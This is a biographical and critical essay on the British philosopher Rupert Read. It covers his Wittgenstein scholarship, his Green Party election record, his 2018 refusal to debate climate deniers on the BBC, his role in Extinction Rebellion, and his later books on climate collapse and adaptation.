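# Rupert Read: philosopher, Green politician and climate campaigner

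## Philosophical training, Wittgenstein scholarship and the University of East Anglia

Rupert Read (born 1966) is a British philosopher, Green politician and climate campaigner. He taught at the University of East Anglia (UEA) in Norwich from 1997 to 2023 and became known academically as an interpreter of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), the Austrian-born philosopher of logic and language. He sat on Norwich City Council for the Green Party from 2004 to 2011 and also stood for the British and European parliaments. He became a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, a movement of non-violent civil disobedience over climate and nature, after it began in October 2018. He now co-directs the Climate Majority Project, which launched publicly in June 2023 and seeks support from people who will not join disruptive protests.

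### Oxford, Rutgers and two puzzles

Read took a first in philosophy, politics and economics at Balliol College, Oxford, in 1987. According to his University of East Anglia profile, Anthony Kenny, Peter Hacker, Gordon Baker and Stephen Mulhall introduced him to Wittgenstein at Oxford. Hacker later became the best-known critic of the reading of Wittgenstein that Read adopted. Read went on to Rutgers University in New Jersey, where Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn taught him what he calls "mainstream" philosophy of language and mind. He left more convinced than before that Wittgenstein had already dissolved it.

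Some biographical notes also list graduate study at Princeton, but Read's *Academic CV* (2025) lists only the Rutgers doctorate, from 1988 to 1995. He writes in his university profile that he worked with Saul Kripke, Cora Diamond and others "at Rutgers and Princeton", so he probably learned from people at Princeton without enrolling there.

His thesis, which Barry Loewer supervised, had the title *Practices without Foundations?: Sceptical readings of Wittgenstein and Goodman*. It joined two puzzles.

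Kripke set out one of them in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same result as plus if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Your past answers don't show which you meant, because they fit both. An instruction you once gave yourself, such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't settle it either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Nor does your disposition to say 125, because it shows only what you will answer, and people are disposed to make mistakes. The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that you meant plus. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this and appeals instead to the agreement of a community, which entitles us to say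 that someone means plus when their answers match ours.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar difficulty about prediction in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. On the same evidence, "all emeralds are green" predicts that the first emerald examined after the date will be green, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. Goodman wanted to explain why we project "green" and not "grue". The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't settle this, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman answered that we project "green" because we have a long record of projecting it, which he called entrenchment.

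In both cases a finite record fits more than one way of going on, and nothing in the record determines which is right. A Wittgensteinian of Read's kind asks why anyone thought a further fact was needed, rather than looking for one. In a paper that Read later helped to reprint, John McDowell traces the demand for such a fact to a picture of a rule as an infinitely long rail, laid down in advance of every use. Without the rail, it can seem that nothing separates adding from "quadding". But McDowell argues that only our trained reactions ever kept the practice consistent, and that this is alarming only to someone who still hopes to inspect language from outside. A pupil who answers 5 has made a mistake by the standards of adding, which rest on no further standard.

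One can fairly object that this is a refusal to answer the question. Read responded by attacking the sceptic's conclusion. He titled a 1995 paper "The unstatability of Kripkean scepticisms", and in a later chapter he asks what sense there could be in the sceptical claim that nobody ever means anything by a word. If no word means anything, neither do the words of that claim. This is a good reason to think that the sceptical argument goes wrong somewhere, though it does not by itself identify the faulty step. Commentators still dispute what sort of argument Kripke gave. Hannah Ginsborg thinks that it needs premises about what a speaker can know, while *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* defends the usual view that it concerns what facts there are.

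### *The New Wittgenstein* and its critics

The chapter against Kripke appeared in *The New Wittgenstein* (Crary and Read, 2000), the edited collection for which scholars know Read best. Thirteen of its fourteen papers oppose the usual account of Wittgenstein's career, according to which he put forward one theory of meaning in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) and replaced it with another in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

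On the older reading of the *Tractatus*, the world consists of simple objects that combine into facts, and language consists of names that combine into propositions. Propositions have meaning because the two kinds of combination mirror each other. But a proposition cannot depict the form that it shares with reality. A proposition with a sense must also be capable of both truth and falsehood. "Light blue is lighter than dark blue" could not be false, so by this test it has no sense. The same goes for "red is a colour" and for almost every sentence in the *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein concludes at the end of the book that whoever understands him will recognise his propositions as nonsensical, and must throw away the ladder after climbing it. Older interpreters took him to mean that some truths remain once the ladder has gone, which language shows but cannot state. The Cambridge philosopher Frank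 Ramsey was already mocking this idea in the 1920s with the remark "what we can't say, we can't say, and we can't whistle it either", a dig at Wittgenstein's talent for whistling.

Cora Diamond, whose work with James Conant is the source of the new reading, calls holding on to those unsayable truths "chickening out". She holds that all nonsense is plain nonsense, so "A is an object" means no more than "A is a frabble". She argues in part that anyone who takes "A is an object" to be a deep necessary truth must also think they understand what it would be for it to be false, and so treats necessity as one of several possible arrangements. Alice Crary adds in her introduction to the volume that finding a forbidden thought inside a nonsensical sentence would require knowing the logical role of each word, and the words in a sentence without sense have no such role.

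On the new reading, the *Tractatus* has a therapeutic aim. Wittgenstein lets his readers believe that they are following a theory of language and world until they notice that they have not been thinking anything. Crary argues that he kept this aim all his life, and that the standard account gets the later work wrong as well. Someone who says we must give up on full objectivity because there is no view of language from outside is still imagining that view and reporting that it is empty. Warren Goldfarb called readers who apply the ladder remark without reservation "resolute", and the label stuck.

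The editors gave the last chapter, *Was He Trying to Whistle It?*, to Hacker, an opponent of the new reading. He thinks that the *Tractatus* is inconsistent and that Wittgenstein came to see this, but he denies that one can rescue the book by declaring that Wittgenstein never meant its doctrines. Hacker argues that the new reading conflicts with the text and with everything Wittgenstein said about it, both while writing it and afterwards. In a 1919 letter, for instance, Wittgenstein told Bertrand Russell that his main point was the distinction between what propositions can say and what can only be shown. Hacker also objects to the method. Diamond exempts the preface and the ladder remark from the charge of nonsense because they are instructions for reading the rest. Yet resolute readers also rely on remarks from the middle of the book about what nonsense is, and by their own account those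 remarks are nonsense too. Hacker later called this methodological incoherence.

He also charges that if only some of the nonsense serves as a rung on the ladder, then Diamond has let "important nonsense" back in. Maurer, in *Is the Resolute Reading Really Inconsistent?*, answers that this confuses logic with psychology. All nonsense is logically alike, but some of it gives us the psychological illusion of understanding, and a writer can work on that illusion. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it does not address the letter to Russell, and the historical evidence remains the resolute readers' weak point. *Lofty Ladders, Rough Ground* argues that Hacker and Diamond are each right about what is wrong with the other's reading, a verdict many onlookers might share.

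The positions had shifted by the time Read and Lavery returned to the subject in *Beyond the Tractatus Wars* (2011). Roger White now granted that all nonsense is plain nonsense but still wanted to keep much of what older interpreters had found in the *Tractatus*. Conant and Ed Dain replied that this compromise fails, because it leads either back to unsayable truths or to logical positivism, the view that metaphysics is simply meaningless. Oskari Kuusela, Read's colleague at East Anglia, tried to combine the two camps. Read and Rob Deans had argued in a 2003 paper, "Nothing is shown", that a resolute reader should give up the idea of showing altogether, and they now accused Conant and Diamond of softening under criticism. They called their uncompromising version "severism", and Goldfarb called that wing "Jacobin".

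Stokhof and van der Does (2023) list Read among the proponents of the resolute reading, alongside Diamond, Conant and Thomas Ricketts. He did not originate it, but he co-edited the collection that made it widely known and then took it further than its founders wished to go.

Read also applied this approach to Wittgenstein's admirers. In the abstract of a 2005 paper, he warns against treating famous terms such as "language-game" and "form of life" as a substitute foundation. He sees them, too, as a ladder to be thrown away after use. *Wittgenstein's Liberatory Philosophy* (2020) extends the approach to the *Philosophical Investigations*, passage by passage. Read had come to prefer "liberatory" to "therapeutic" because a patient submits to a cure, whereas he wanted readers to free themselves from compulsive habits of thought. He also calls the work ethical. He continued to set Wittgenstein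 against Kripke, contrasting Wittgenstein's "philosophy of freedom" with Kripke's "philosophy of mere anarchy" in the title of a later chapter.

### Kuhn, social science, film and scientism

Before he came to Norwich, Read taught for two years in Manchester, where he met sociologists who used Wittgenstein to criticise their own discipline. One of them, Wes Sharrock, became a regular co-author. Their *Kuhn: Philosopher of Scientific Revolution* (2002) is about Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that science moves through upheavals in which scientists change their standards as well as their theories. Sharrock and Read defend Kuhn against the many philosophers who took him for a relativist. They argue that he was closer to Wittgenstein, and was trying to dispel a false picture of scientific progress rather than offer a rival theory of truth.

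*There Is No Such Thing as Social Science* (2008), which Read wrote with Sharrock and Phil Hutchinson, defends the philosopher Peter Winch. (A few listings, including Econ Journal Watch, give "a Social Science"; the CV omits the "a".) Winch held that we cannot identify what people are doing without the concepts they act on. An observer who recorded only arm movements and marks on paper would not know that people were voting. Understanding voting is therefore more like learning a language than discovering a law of nature. Most social scientists could accept this and reply that, once they know what a vote is, they can count votes and test what raises turnout. The dispute over whether such work is "science" is then partly about the word. The book's argument is stronger against researchers who expect human conduct to follow laws like those of physics. In *Wittgenstein among the Sciences* (2012),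 Read extended the argument to economics, linguistics and cognitive science.

His work on cinema starts from the idea that a film can do philosophy, not just illustrate it. He edited *Film as Philosophy* (2005) with Jerry Goodenough, and in a 2015 article he set film and literature against Derek Parfit's analytic theory of personal identity. He published *A Film-Philosophy of Ecology and Enlightenment* in 2019.

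In this work Read opposes scientism, the belief that the methods of natural science are the right ones for every serious question. His climate campaigning relies on science, but he objects when people hand over questions of meaning or value to experts in measurement. He extends this criticism to politics, attacking the assumption that technical progress brings social benefit. He later drew on Wittgenstein's last notes, *On Certainty*, to defend precaution. The political claim needs its own evidence, however, because one could agree with everything Read says about Winch and still think that economic growth has, on balance, done people good.

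### The post at East Anglia

Different sources call Read a reader, an associate professor or a professor. According to his CV, he joined UEA as a lecturer in 1997 and became a senior lecturer in spring 2003 and an associate professor in summer 2007. "Reader", the traditional British title for the rank below professor, appears in his 2011 book and in Times Higher Education's *Impact agenda 'enables climate change scholar-activists'* (2019). It seems to be another name for the post he gained in 2007, since the CV lists no separate promotion. The Oxford University Department for Continuing Education describes him as an associate professor for all 26 years, but according to the CV he held lower posts for the first ten.

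Read was never a full professor at the University of East Anglia. The university's *Emeritus Appointments* page lists him under Emeritus Associate Professors, with the date 2023, and not under Emeritus Professors. Read himself uses the title more loosely, heading his CV "Emeritus Professor" and calling himself "a former Professor of Philosophy" on his Substack.

By 2019 he had cut his hours and salary to make time for campaigning. On 10 August 2023, in *UEA humanities cuts reflect inability of academia to confront climate crisis*, Read (2023) announced that he was taking voluntary severance. The immediate reason was the university's finances. Compulsory redundancies were coming, and he expected the research environment afterwards to be "more scientistic, less humanities-friendly". He claimed that the arts and humanities were bearing most of the cuts although they had run a surplus for years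 and subsidised the rest of the university.

His deeper reason was that he had come to think academia "constitutively ill suited" to dealing with the destruction of the systems that keep people alive. His example was the "impact agenda", under which British universities must show that their research has effects outside academia. He admitted that he had benefited from it, since it made his public work valuable to his department. But one measure of success was a rise in GDP, which counts against any scholar whose research concludes that growth should stop.

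According to the article, he was in post until 31 August, but Read (2024), in *Climate realism needs to go mainstream, beginning in universities*, dates the severance agreement to September. 31 August is the safer date for the end of his employment because he had announced the severance before September. He planned to spend most of his time running the Climate Majority Project.

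## Green Party politics, the BBC dispute and Extinction Rebellion

### Elections

Read first won public office in June 2004, when voters in Wensum ward elected him to Norwich City Council. He was one of 13 Green councillors, was their transport spokesperson and sat on the joint highways committee of the city and county councils. The Greens kept the seat when he stepped down in May 2011. He never won a seat in the British or European parliaments.

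| Date | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2007 | Norwich City Council, Wensum ward | Elected, then re-elected with 49% |
| June 2009 | European Parliament, East of England (first on the list) | Greens 8.8%, no seat |
| July 2009 | Norwich North by-election | 9.7%, fifth |
| May 2014 | European Parliament, East of England (first on the list) | Greens 8.5%, no seat |
| May 2015 | General election, Cambridge | 8%, fourth |
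| May 2019 | European Parliament, East of England (second on the list) | One Green seat, for Catherine Rowett |

Read narrowly missed winning a seat in the 2009 European election. Officials awarded the East of England's seven seats one at a time under the d'Hondt rule, which divides each party's vote by one more than the number of seats it has already won and gives the next seat to the party with the highest figure. Based on the votes in Election Polling's *European Parliament Election 2009 Results*, the last seat went to the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which had 313,921 votes and one seat already, giving it a figure of 156,960. The Greens were next with 141,016. They needed another 15,945 votes, which was 11% more than they got but just under 1% of all the votes cast, so the Green Party (2009) was right to announce that Read had come within 1% of a seat.

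It is harder to say the same of 2014. Some accounts say UKIP again beat Read to the last seat, but based on the vote totals in BBC News' *East of England*, the Conservatives took it, with 148,856 to the Greens' 133,331 under the seat-allocation formula. The gap was about the same as before, but this time Labour and UKIP were also closer than the Greens to winning another seat.

The Norwich North by-election came seven weeks after the 2009 European vote, in which the Greens had topped the poll in Norwich. The constituency also takes in suburbs outside the city, where Read had less to build on. He won 3,350 votes and finished behind UKIP (Macintyre, 2009, *An inevitably bad result for Labour*). The Green Party (2009) called this its best performance in a Westminster by-election, ahead of the 7.4% it had won in Haltemprice and Howden in 2008. Labour and the Liberal Democrats had sat out that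 earlier contest, which makes Read's share more impressive. The record stood until the Somerton and Frome by-election of 2023. The party also boasted of "more than tripling" its vote since 2005, which is true of its share but not of its number of votes, which rose from 1,252 to 3,350.

In 2019 Read stood second to Rowett, a fellow philosopher at East Anglia, and became her special adviser when she won.

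### Guardians of the future

Read has also been the Green Party's transport spokesperson and its East of England co-ordinator. For some years he chaired Green House, a think tank started in 2011 to develop green ideas without following a party line. Green House published his most ambitious constitutional proposal.

In *Guardians of the Future*, Read (2012) argues that if democracy is rule by the people, and a people outlasts everyone now alive, then the living are ruling over others who have no say. He draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Future people cannot vote, so Read wants others to hold a veto on their behalf.

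Hungary already had a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, who could investigate environmental harm and ask for the suspension of some official decisions, but could do little about new laws. János Zlinszky, who worked for the commissioner, told Read that the office was a watchdog "as opposed to a guard-dog". Read wanted an institution with more power over new laws.

About twelve Guardians would form a third house of Parliament. They would be chosen by lottery, like jurors, from everyone on the electoral register who had not opted out. They would train for most of a year, swear to uphold the basic needs of future people, and serve a single term of five to eight years. They could veto all or part of a new law that threatened those needs, and could force a review of an existing law in response to petitions. Read left further powers open for discussion, including the power to propose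 laws and, if the Guardians were unanimous, to strike down old ones. The Supreme Court could stop them from exceeding their remit, but could not overturn their judgement within it. To let people get used to the idea, he suggested starting with guardians for local councils and waiting about seven years before creating the national body.

The democratic objection is that a dozen unelected people could overrule an elected Parliament. Read had met a version of this objection in 2009, when Left Foot Forward published an early form of the idea in *All Government decisions should be subject to veto*. A commenter, Tim Worstall, paraphrased the proposal as "Please give the Green Party a veto over everything". Read's reply probably strengthened Worstall's suspicion. Half joking, he asked whether future people would really vote Tory, and he suggested that they would prefer the precautionary principle,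 which requires anyone proposing an action that might cause severe, widespread harm to show that it is safe.

By 2012 he had a better answer, which was that elections would reproduce the short-term party politics he wanted to escape, whereas a lottery would give every citizen the same chance of serving and leave no green elite in control. He still expected the Guardians to lean towards precaution, but he accepted that he could not know this, and he counted the uncertainty as a merit of the scheme. The Guardians would deliberate largely in public and give reasons for their decisions, which Parliament need not do. If living people complained that they could not appeal against a veto, Read would ask what future people can do about the decisions we make now.

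Much of this rests on a strained comparison with juries. A jury decides one case under a law that Parliament can change, whereas the Guardians would judge budgets and planning laws for years, often on disputed forecasts, and voters could not remove them. Twelve people is also a small sample. If they were drawn by lottery from equal numbers of men and women, about one panel in seven would have nine or more of the same sex, and Read was against balancing the panel by social group. He says that the Guardians would answer to posterity, but this gives nobody alive a remedy against a bad decision. He offers sceptics a stronger argument, that future people need our care whether or not they count as part of the electorate. But this would justify a body with the power to delay laws and demand reasons just as well as one with a veto.

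Read launched the proposal at the House of Commons on 10 January 2012. The speakers included Labour's Jon Cruddas and the Green MP Caroline Lucas, with whom he published a report in 2026. The Intergenerational Foundation's *Dr Rupert Read launches his "Guardians of the Future" proposal* (2012) noted that he did not expect early success.

His university later claimed that the idea had influenced the United Nations. According to the University of East Anglia's *Establishing a body of ‘Guardians for future generations’*, a coalition of charities that had discussed Read's drafts asked in October 2011 for UN "High Commissioners for Future Generations", and a similar post appeared in the draft agreement for the 2012 Rio summit. Governments left it out of the final text, but the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, announced that he would appoint a special representative instead. This is thin evidence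 of Read's influence, because Hungary already offered a model for such a post and the UN version had neither the lottery nor the veto that made his proposal distinctive.

### The refusal to debate on the BBC

In the hot summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire asked Read to debate a climate change denier. He refused and said so on Twitter, asking people to share the message if they agreed. The copy of the tweet in *Sorry, BBC* (Read 2018) is dated Tuesday 31 July. However, Read's article in the Guardian places the call on a Wednesday, and Sinclair's *No more climate cranks on our screens* dates the tweet to 1 August. On any of this evidence, the biographies that put the refusal in June are wrong.

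Read (2018) recalls in *It started out with a tweet* that he had hoped for 30 or 40 retweets but had 1,000 by bedtime and 10,000 by the next morning. The total later reached 42,000. On 2 August the Guardian published his article *I won’t go on the BBC if it supplies climate change deniers*. In it, he compared the scientific debate to the one about whether smoking causes cancer, and offered to discuss other questions, such as whether the Paris climate agreement went far enough. He added that even real doubt about the science would not justify inaction when the possible harm was so great. He also proposed a boycott, arguing that if everyone refused to debate deniers, the BBC would have to change its approach because it could not defend letting a denier speak unopposed. The plan's weakness was already apparent, since a climate scientist had taken his place and the programme had gone ahead.

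Later that month he organised a letter to the Guardian, which 60 people signed, including the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and the columnist George Monbiot. On 6 September Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news and current affairs, sent journalists a four-page guide to reporting climate change and offered them a one-hour course. The guide included the line "You do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate." Read wrote that his side appeared to have won.

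The University of East Anglia's *Reinterpreting the Precautionary Principle and elaborating its consequences*, a submission to a national assessment of research, credits the policy change to Read's letter. It quotes a BBC wildlife programme-maker who says that Read "played the pivotal role". This is some evidence of his influence, but the programme-maker did not work in news, and universities write these submissions to claim as much influence as they can. The submission also says the guidance came a month after the letter, when the gap was less than two weeks. In Tax Research UK's *A campaign win* (2018), a fellow campaigner gave Read "massive credit" and also quoted the Guardian's report that the move followed "a series of apologies and censures".

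Those censures began well before Read's tweet. In August 2017 Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, told Radio 4's Today programme that average world temperatures had "slightly declined", and the presenter did not challenge him. That October, the BBC's complaints unit found that the interview had breached the corporation's guidelines (BBC News, *BBC wrong to not challenge climate sceptic Lord Lawson*). In April 2018 the regulator, Ofcom, ruled that it had also broken broadcasting rules, Ofcom's first finding against the BBC since taking over the corporation's regulation in 2017. Ofcom said it was concerned that Today had made a similar mistake before (BBC News, *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards*). Snopes (2018) traces the criticism of "false balance" back to a review that the BBC commissioned in 2010.

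Hickman (2018), who obtained the guide, links it to the Ofcom ruling in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. In her email, Unsworth gave other reasons: the summer's extreme weather, a forthcoming report from the UN's climate panel and demand from younger audiences. She did not mention Read, though an executive would be unlikely to admit that a boycott had influenced her. He probably added to the pressure and may have affected the timing. But the regulator had already found the BBC in breach, which gave the BBC a stronger reason to act than a viral tweet could. If the BBC started preparing its training course before August, Read's campaign cannot have prompted it.

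The guidance also fell short of a ban, because it allowed that there might be "occasions to hear from a denier", provided that a knowledgeable interviewer challenged them. A month later Newsnight invited the American sceptic Myron Ebell, and The Canary's *After last night the BBC's impartiality guidelines aren't worth the paper* (2018) accused the BBC of ignoring its own advice.

### Extinction Rebellion

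In 2018 Read watched a video talk by Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion (XR), and phoned her the same day. In *Extinction Rebellion* (Read and Alexander, 2020), a collection of his essays, he recalls that he had been giving similar warnings for a couple of years, but that XR also had a plan, which was new to him. He helped to write an open letter that introduced the group to the public that October, and on 31 October he and Bradbrook hosted XR's launch in Parliament Square, where hundreds of people blocked access to Parliament. A second letter followed in December.

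The plan was for unprecedented numbers of people to accept arrest, supported by a larger group, until the government gave way. XR demanded that the government declare a climate and ecological emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly. The assembly's members would be chosen by lottery, as in Read's plan for the Guardians.

Extinction Rebellion brought parts of central London to a standstill in April 2019. Read sat on its political strategy team and spoke for it on national radio and television. On the BBC's Politics Live, he got a Conservative minister, Nadhim Zahawi, and a Labour MP, Jenny Chapman, to agree to meet the group.

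On 30 April he was one of five XR representatives who met Michael Gove, the environment secretary. The others were the XR co-founder Clare Farrell, the climate lawyer Farhana Yamin, the writer Sam Knights and a 14-year-old student, Felix Ottaway O'Mahony. They asked Gove to declare an emergency on behalf of his department. He declined, saying he needed agreement across the government, but promised to discuss a citizens' assembly with the mayor of London and to meet XR again within a month. In a survey of nearly 6,000 XR members before the meeting, 54% had named a declaration by the department as the most important thing it could achieve, according to Extinction Rebellion's *The International Rebellion continues* (2019), so by that measure the meeting failed. Read took some comfort from the discussion of Britain's record, saying that "the game seems to be up" for its claim to climate leadership.

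The next day, 1 May, the House of Commons became the first national parliament to declare a climate emergency. The minister at the meeting had refused, and the motion that MPs approved came from the Labour opposition, so the protests as a whole are a more plausible influence than the meeting. They had kept the subject in the news for two weeks, and MPs adopted language close to XR's first demand. But pupils had been striking from school for months and many local councils had already declared emergencies, so the dates alone cannot show how much XR contributed. The vote did not commit the government to XR's programme. The Sierra Club's *Climate Activists Are Rebelling. Are Politicians Finally Listening?* called it symbolic, and the target that became law that June was net zero by 2050, 25 years later than XR wanted.

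Gove kept his promise of a second meeting, which Zahawi also attended. Extinction Rebellion (2019) reported that Gove agreed to include "embodied emissions", such as those from making imported goods, in claims about Britain's progress. The group was unsure whether he would follow through.

Read spoke for XR again during its October protests, and appeared on the BBC's Question Time. That month protesters climbed onto a Tube train at Canning Town in east London during the morning rush hour, and angry commuters dragged them down. Read included an apology for the incident in his book. In November he told Times Higher Education that he was urging XR to move away from protests "that can be portrayed as targeting ordinary people" and to concentrate on rich corporations. The same worry later led him to argue for a "moderate flank", a broad, lawful wing of the climate movement. In line with his advice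 to XR, he arranged the leak in 2020 of a report in which JP Morgan, a major funder of fossil fuels, warned clients about the economic risks of climate change.

He judges XR favourably overall in the book. In his May 2020 preface, he credits it with "real, rapid change in public attitudes" and defends non-violence partly because he thinks history shows it often works better than violence. He does not try to separate XR's effect from that of the school strikes, and he had reason to be generous as an insider who was giving his proceeds to the group. But the collection includes a memo to fellow organisers titled "Change of Theory?", and he headed his chapter on the Conservatives' December 2019 election victory "2025 No More?". He supported XR's decision to pause most physical protests during the pandemic, and hoped that people who had felt vulnerable to a virus would come to feel vulnerable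 to climate breakdown too.

Read gave up the role of XR spokesperson because he had decided not to speak to any outlet that Rupert Murdoch owned "until climate change is front page news", and he thought this boycott would make him less effective in the role. Murdoch's British titles include the Sun and the Times, and his company also owned talkRadio, where Read had argued XR's case in April 2019. A spokesperson who kept to the boycott could not have answered XR's critics in those outlets.

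## Climate books and the Climate Majority Project

### *This Civilisation Is Finished* and *Parents for a Future*

Late in 2018, as Extinction Rebellion was starting, Read told students at Cambridge that his generation had failed them. Jem Bendell (2021), a University of Cumbria professor who later edited a book with Read, recalls in *Deep Adaptation the book* that some science communicators condemned Read for this. Read answers such complaints by saying that raising the alarm during a fire does not make someone an alarmist.

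The talk shared its title with one of his articles and with the book that followed. *This Civilisation Is Finished* (Read and Alexander, 2019) is a conversation between Read and Samuel Alexander, an Australian writer on degrowth and simple living, about what comes after globalised, growth-based capitalism. Read sees three possible futures. Industrial civilisation could collapse completely, perhaps through failed harvests, and leave humanity extinct or nearly so. It could collapse but give rise to a successor, with many millions of deaths. Or it could transform itself fast enough to avoid collapse. He thinks the second very likely and the third by far the least likely, and he complains that environmentalists have prepared only for the third.

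Read calls this civilisation finished in all three cases, because even the third would require changes so great that they would produce a different civilisation. The title is therefore almost true by definition. His ranking of the cases is the more important claim, and it rests on a forecast that the world will miss the Paris climate targets and so will probably warm by at least three or four degrees. He had good reason to expect missed targets but was too confident about how much warming would follow. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected existing policies to lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, which is dangerous but below Read's minimum.

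He argues that uncertainty about such figures is no comfort. The forecasts may be wrong in either direction, and he gives more weight to the chance that things turn out worse. The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean a disaster that almost nobody expects. Read calls climate breakdown a "white swan", because anyone who knows the basic science should expect it.

*Parents for a Future* (2021) argues from parents' love for their children rather than from a forecast. You love your children and want their lives to go well. They will probably love their own children just as much, so their lives cannot go well if they have to watch those children suffer. For your children's sake, then, you have reason to care how your grandchildren will live, and the same reasoning applies to every later generation. You cannot protect your own descendants separately, since they will depend on other people's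 descendants and on a habitable planet. Read had looked for an institution to defend future people in *Guardians of the Future*, and here he adds a motive for defending them that does not require anyone to be impartial.

The argument is weakest on whether care passes down the chain undiminished. If it halved with each generation, less than a thousandth would be left after ten. But Read hardly needs ten generations, since two are enough to give a parent a stake in how hot the planet is next century. A child born in 2020 will be 80 in 2100, and her children could live well beyond that.

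### *Deep Adaptation* and the dispute over collapse

Bendell had gone further than Read. His paper *Deep Adaptation* (2018) concluded that climate change had made the near-term collapse of society inevitable. His university published it after a journal rejected it, and by 2021 it had around a million downloads.

In July 2020 openDemocracy published *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, 2020), a long rebuttal by three scientifically trained members of Extinction Rebellion and other climate groups. They agreed that there was an emergency, that it justified mass disruption and that some form of collapse was plausible unless governments made enormous efforts. But they denied that collapse was inevitable, and feared that believing it was would weaken people's resolve.

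Their scientific case concentrated on two feedbacks. Bendell had cited the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams for the view that the Arctic would be ice-free in summer within a few years, and that this would increase the warming from carbon dioxide by half. Half of that warming is about 0.4°C. Research cited by Nicholas and colleagues puts the effect of ice-free summers at about 0.15°C, and suggests that 0.4°C would require the Arctic to be ice-free all year round. Bendell also discussed the danger that methane frozen under the seabed would escape suddenly. Reviews of the evidence found this unlikely in the twenty-first century, partly because microbes consume much of the gas before it leaves the water. Bendell's supporters had since turned to "tipping cascades", in which one climate threshold triggers the next. The paper behind that idea was speculative, put the lowest starting point at 2°C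 of warming, and described changes over centuries or millennia.

Bendell replied with line-by-line annotations, in which he conceded and corrected the mistake about summer and year-round ice. He said that inevitability was his personal view and that deep adaptation did not depend on it. He admitted that the original paper had implied otherwise, and he changed the wording in a second edition published 13 days after the critique. He also denied that his case rested on ice and methane, saying that he had in mind the inability of complex societies to change fast enough. But he acknowledged that the paper had neither explained this nor defined collapse, and his critics could quote his own statement that its summary of the science was the core from which "everything then flows".

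Naresh Giangrande, a co-founder of the first Transition Town, offered another defence in The Ecologist's *Is Deep Adaptation good science?*, arguing that deep adaptation had become a movement of scholars and activists rather than a single paper. That is a fair reason to keep discussing preparation for collapse, but it does not support the prediction itself, on which the critics made the stronger case.

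The following year, Bendell and Read (2021) published an edited book, also called *Deep Adaptation*. They define societal collapse as an "uneven ending" of the ways in which industrial consumer societies provide food, shelter, health, security and meaning. Collapse in this sense need not be sudden, but society does not return to its previous state. They say that people have treated the subject as taboo, and that it is truly defeatist to refuse to plan for collapse.

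Bendell and Read disagree about how certain collapse is. In *A Year of Deep Adaptation*, Bendell explains that he prefers "inevitable" to "likely" or "near certain" because he thinks collapse is now unavoidable, given how politicians behave and how attached modern culture is to progress and control. The subtitle of Read's own chapter, "Riding Two Horses", refers to "potential" collapse. The two horses are the effort to transform society in time and preparation in case that effort fails. Read had called the outcome "almost surely" fatal in 2019, so the two men's views are close, but his gives people a reason to keep trying to prevent collapse while treating deep adaptation as insurance.

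The joint book blurs this difference by defining deep adaptation as a response to "potential, probable or inevitable" collapse. Green House's *Deep Adaptation*, a review from the think tank that Read once chaired, criticises this wording as a sign that the editors were trying to cover too many possibilities. The criticism is fair, because it makes sense both to prepare for a collapse that might happen and to try to prevent it, but there is no point in trying to prevent one that is inevitable.

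### Grief, honesty and "thrutopia"

Read's next two books are about living with this knowledge. *Why Climate Breakdown Matters* (2022) argues that grief for what we are losing shows how much we value it, and that people who mourn together can form the communities they will need in disasters. *Do You Want to Know the Truth?* (2022) recommends what he calls climate honesty. He thinks that campaigners who keep saying there is just enough time to avoid dangerous warming lose credibility with each missed deadline, whereas admitting failure earns trust and frees the energy people put into pretending. Whether bad news affects most people this way is an empirical question, and Bendell's critics had feared the opposite effect.

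*Transformative Adaptation* (2024), which he edited with the environmental educator Morgan Phillips and the novelist Manda Scott, covers practical responses. Transformative adaptation means choosing measures that prepare a community for damage while changing how it lives. For example, restoring the peat moors upstream of a town slows the water, stores carbon, brings back wildlife and gives local people work to do together, whereas a flood wall protects the town but takes a lot of concrete and changes nothing else. The approach falls between conventional adaptation, which aims to keep society as it is, and deep adaptation, which assumes society will collapse.

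Read calls stories about this middle way "thrutopias". They imagine people getting through a hard period and finding something worthwhile in it, whereas utopias describe a perfect society without a route to it and dystopias warn without offering a way out. Scott has since taught a course on writing thrutopias.

Read (2026) gives a worked example in *A Climate Majority Scenario*. In 2033 a severe El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, ruins harvests across parts of North America. Millions of neighbourhoods already share gardens and water stores, and countries that have prepared to ration food fare best, especially their poorest citizens. Insurers no longer cover much of the fossil fuel industry. But rich Latin Americans fund black markets to undermine rationing, and in 2034 floods destroy more crops and many people lose heart. The detail makes the scenario more useful than a slogan,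 although nearly everything that succeeds in it is something Read already supports.

### From moderate flank to Climate Majority Project

In essays in 2021, Read argued that Extinction Rebellion had done what a radical group could do by pushing climate up the agenda and making bolder demands respectable. But it had attracted far fewer people than its plan required, and most people who worried about the climate would never block a road or risk arrest. He saw room for a moderate flank, in which people would act lawfully through their jobs, professions and neighbourhoods. He wanted it to use moderate methods while treating the danger as urgently as Extinction Rebellion did.

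Read was adapting the idea of the "radical flank effect", a term the sociologist Herbert Haines coined in 1984 after studying the American civil rights movement. Haines found that the rise of more radical black organisations had led white donors to give more to moderate ones. On this account, radicals help moderates by making them look reasonable. Read added that the climate movement had too few moderate organisations ready to benefit.

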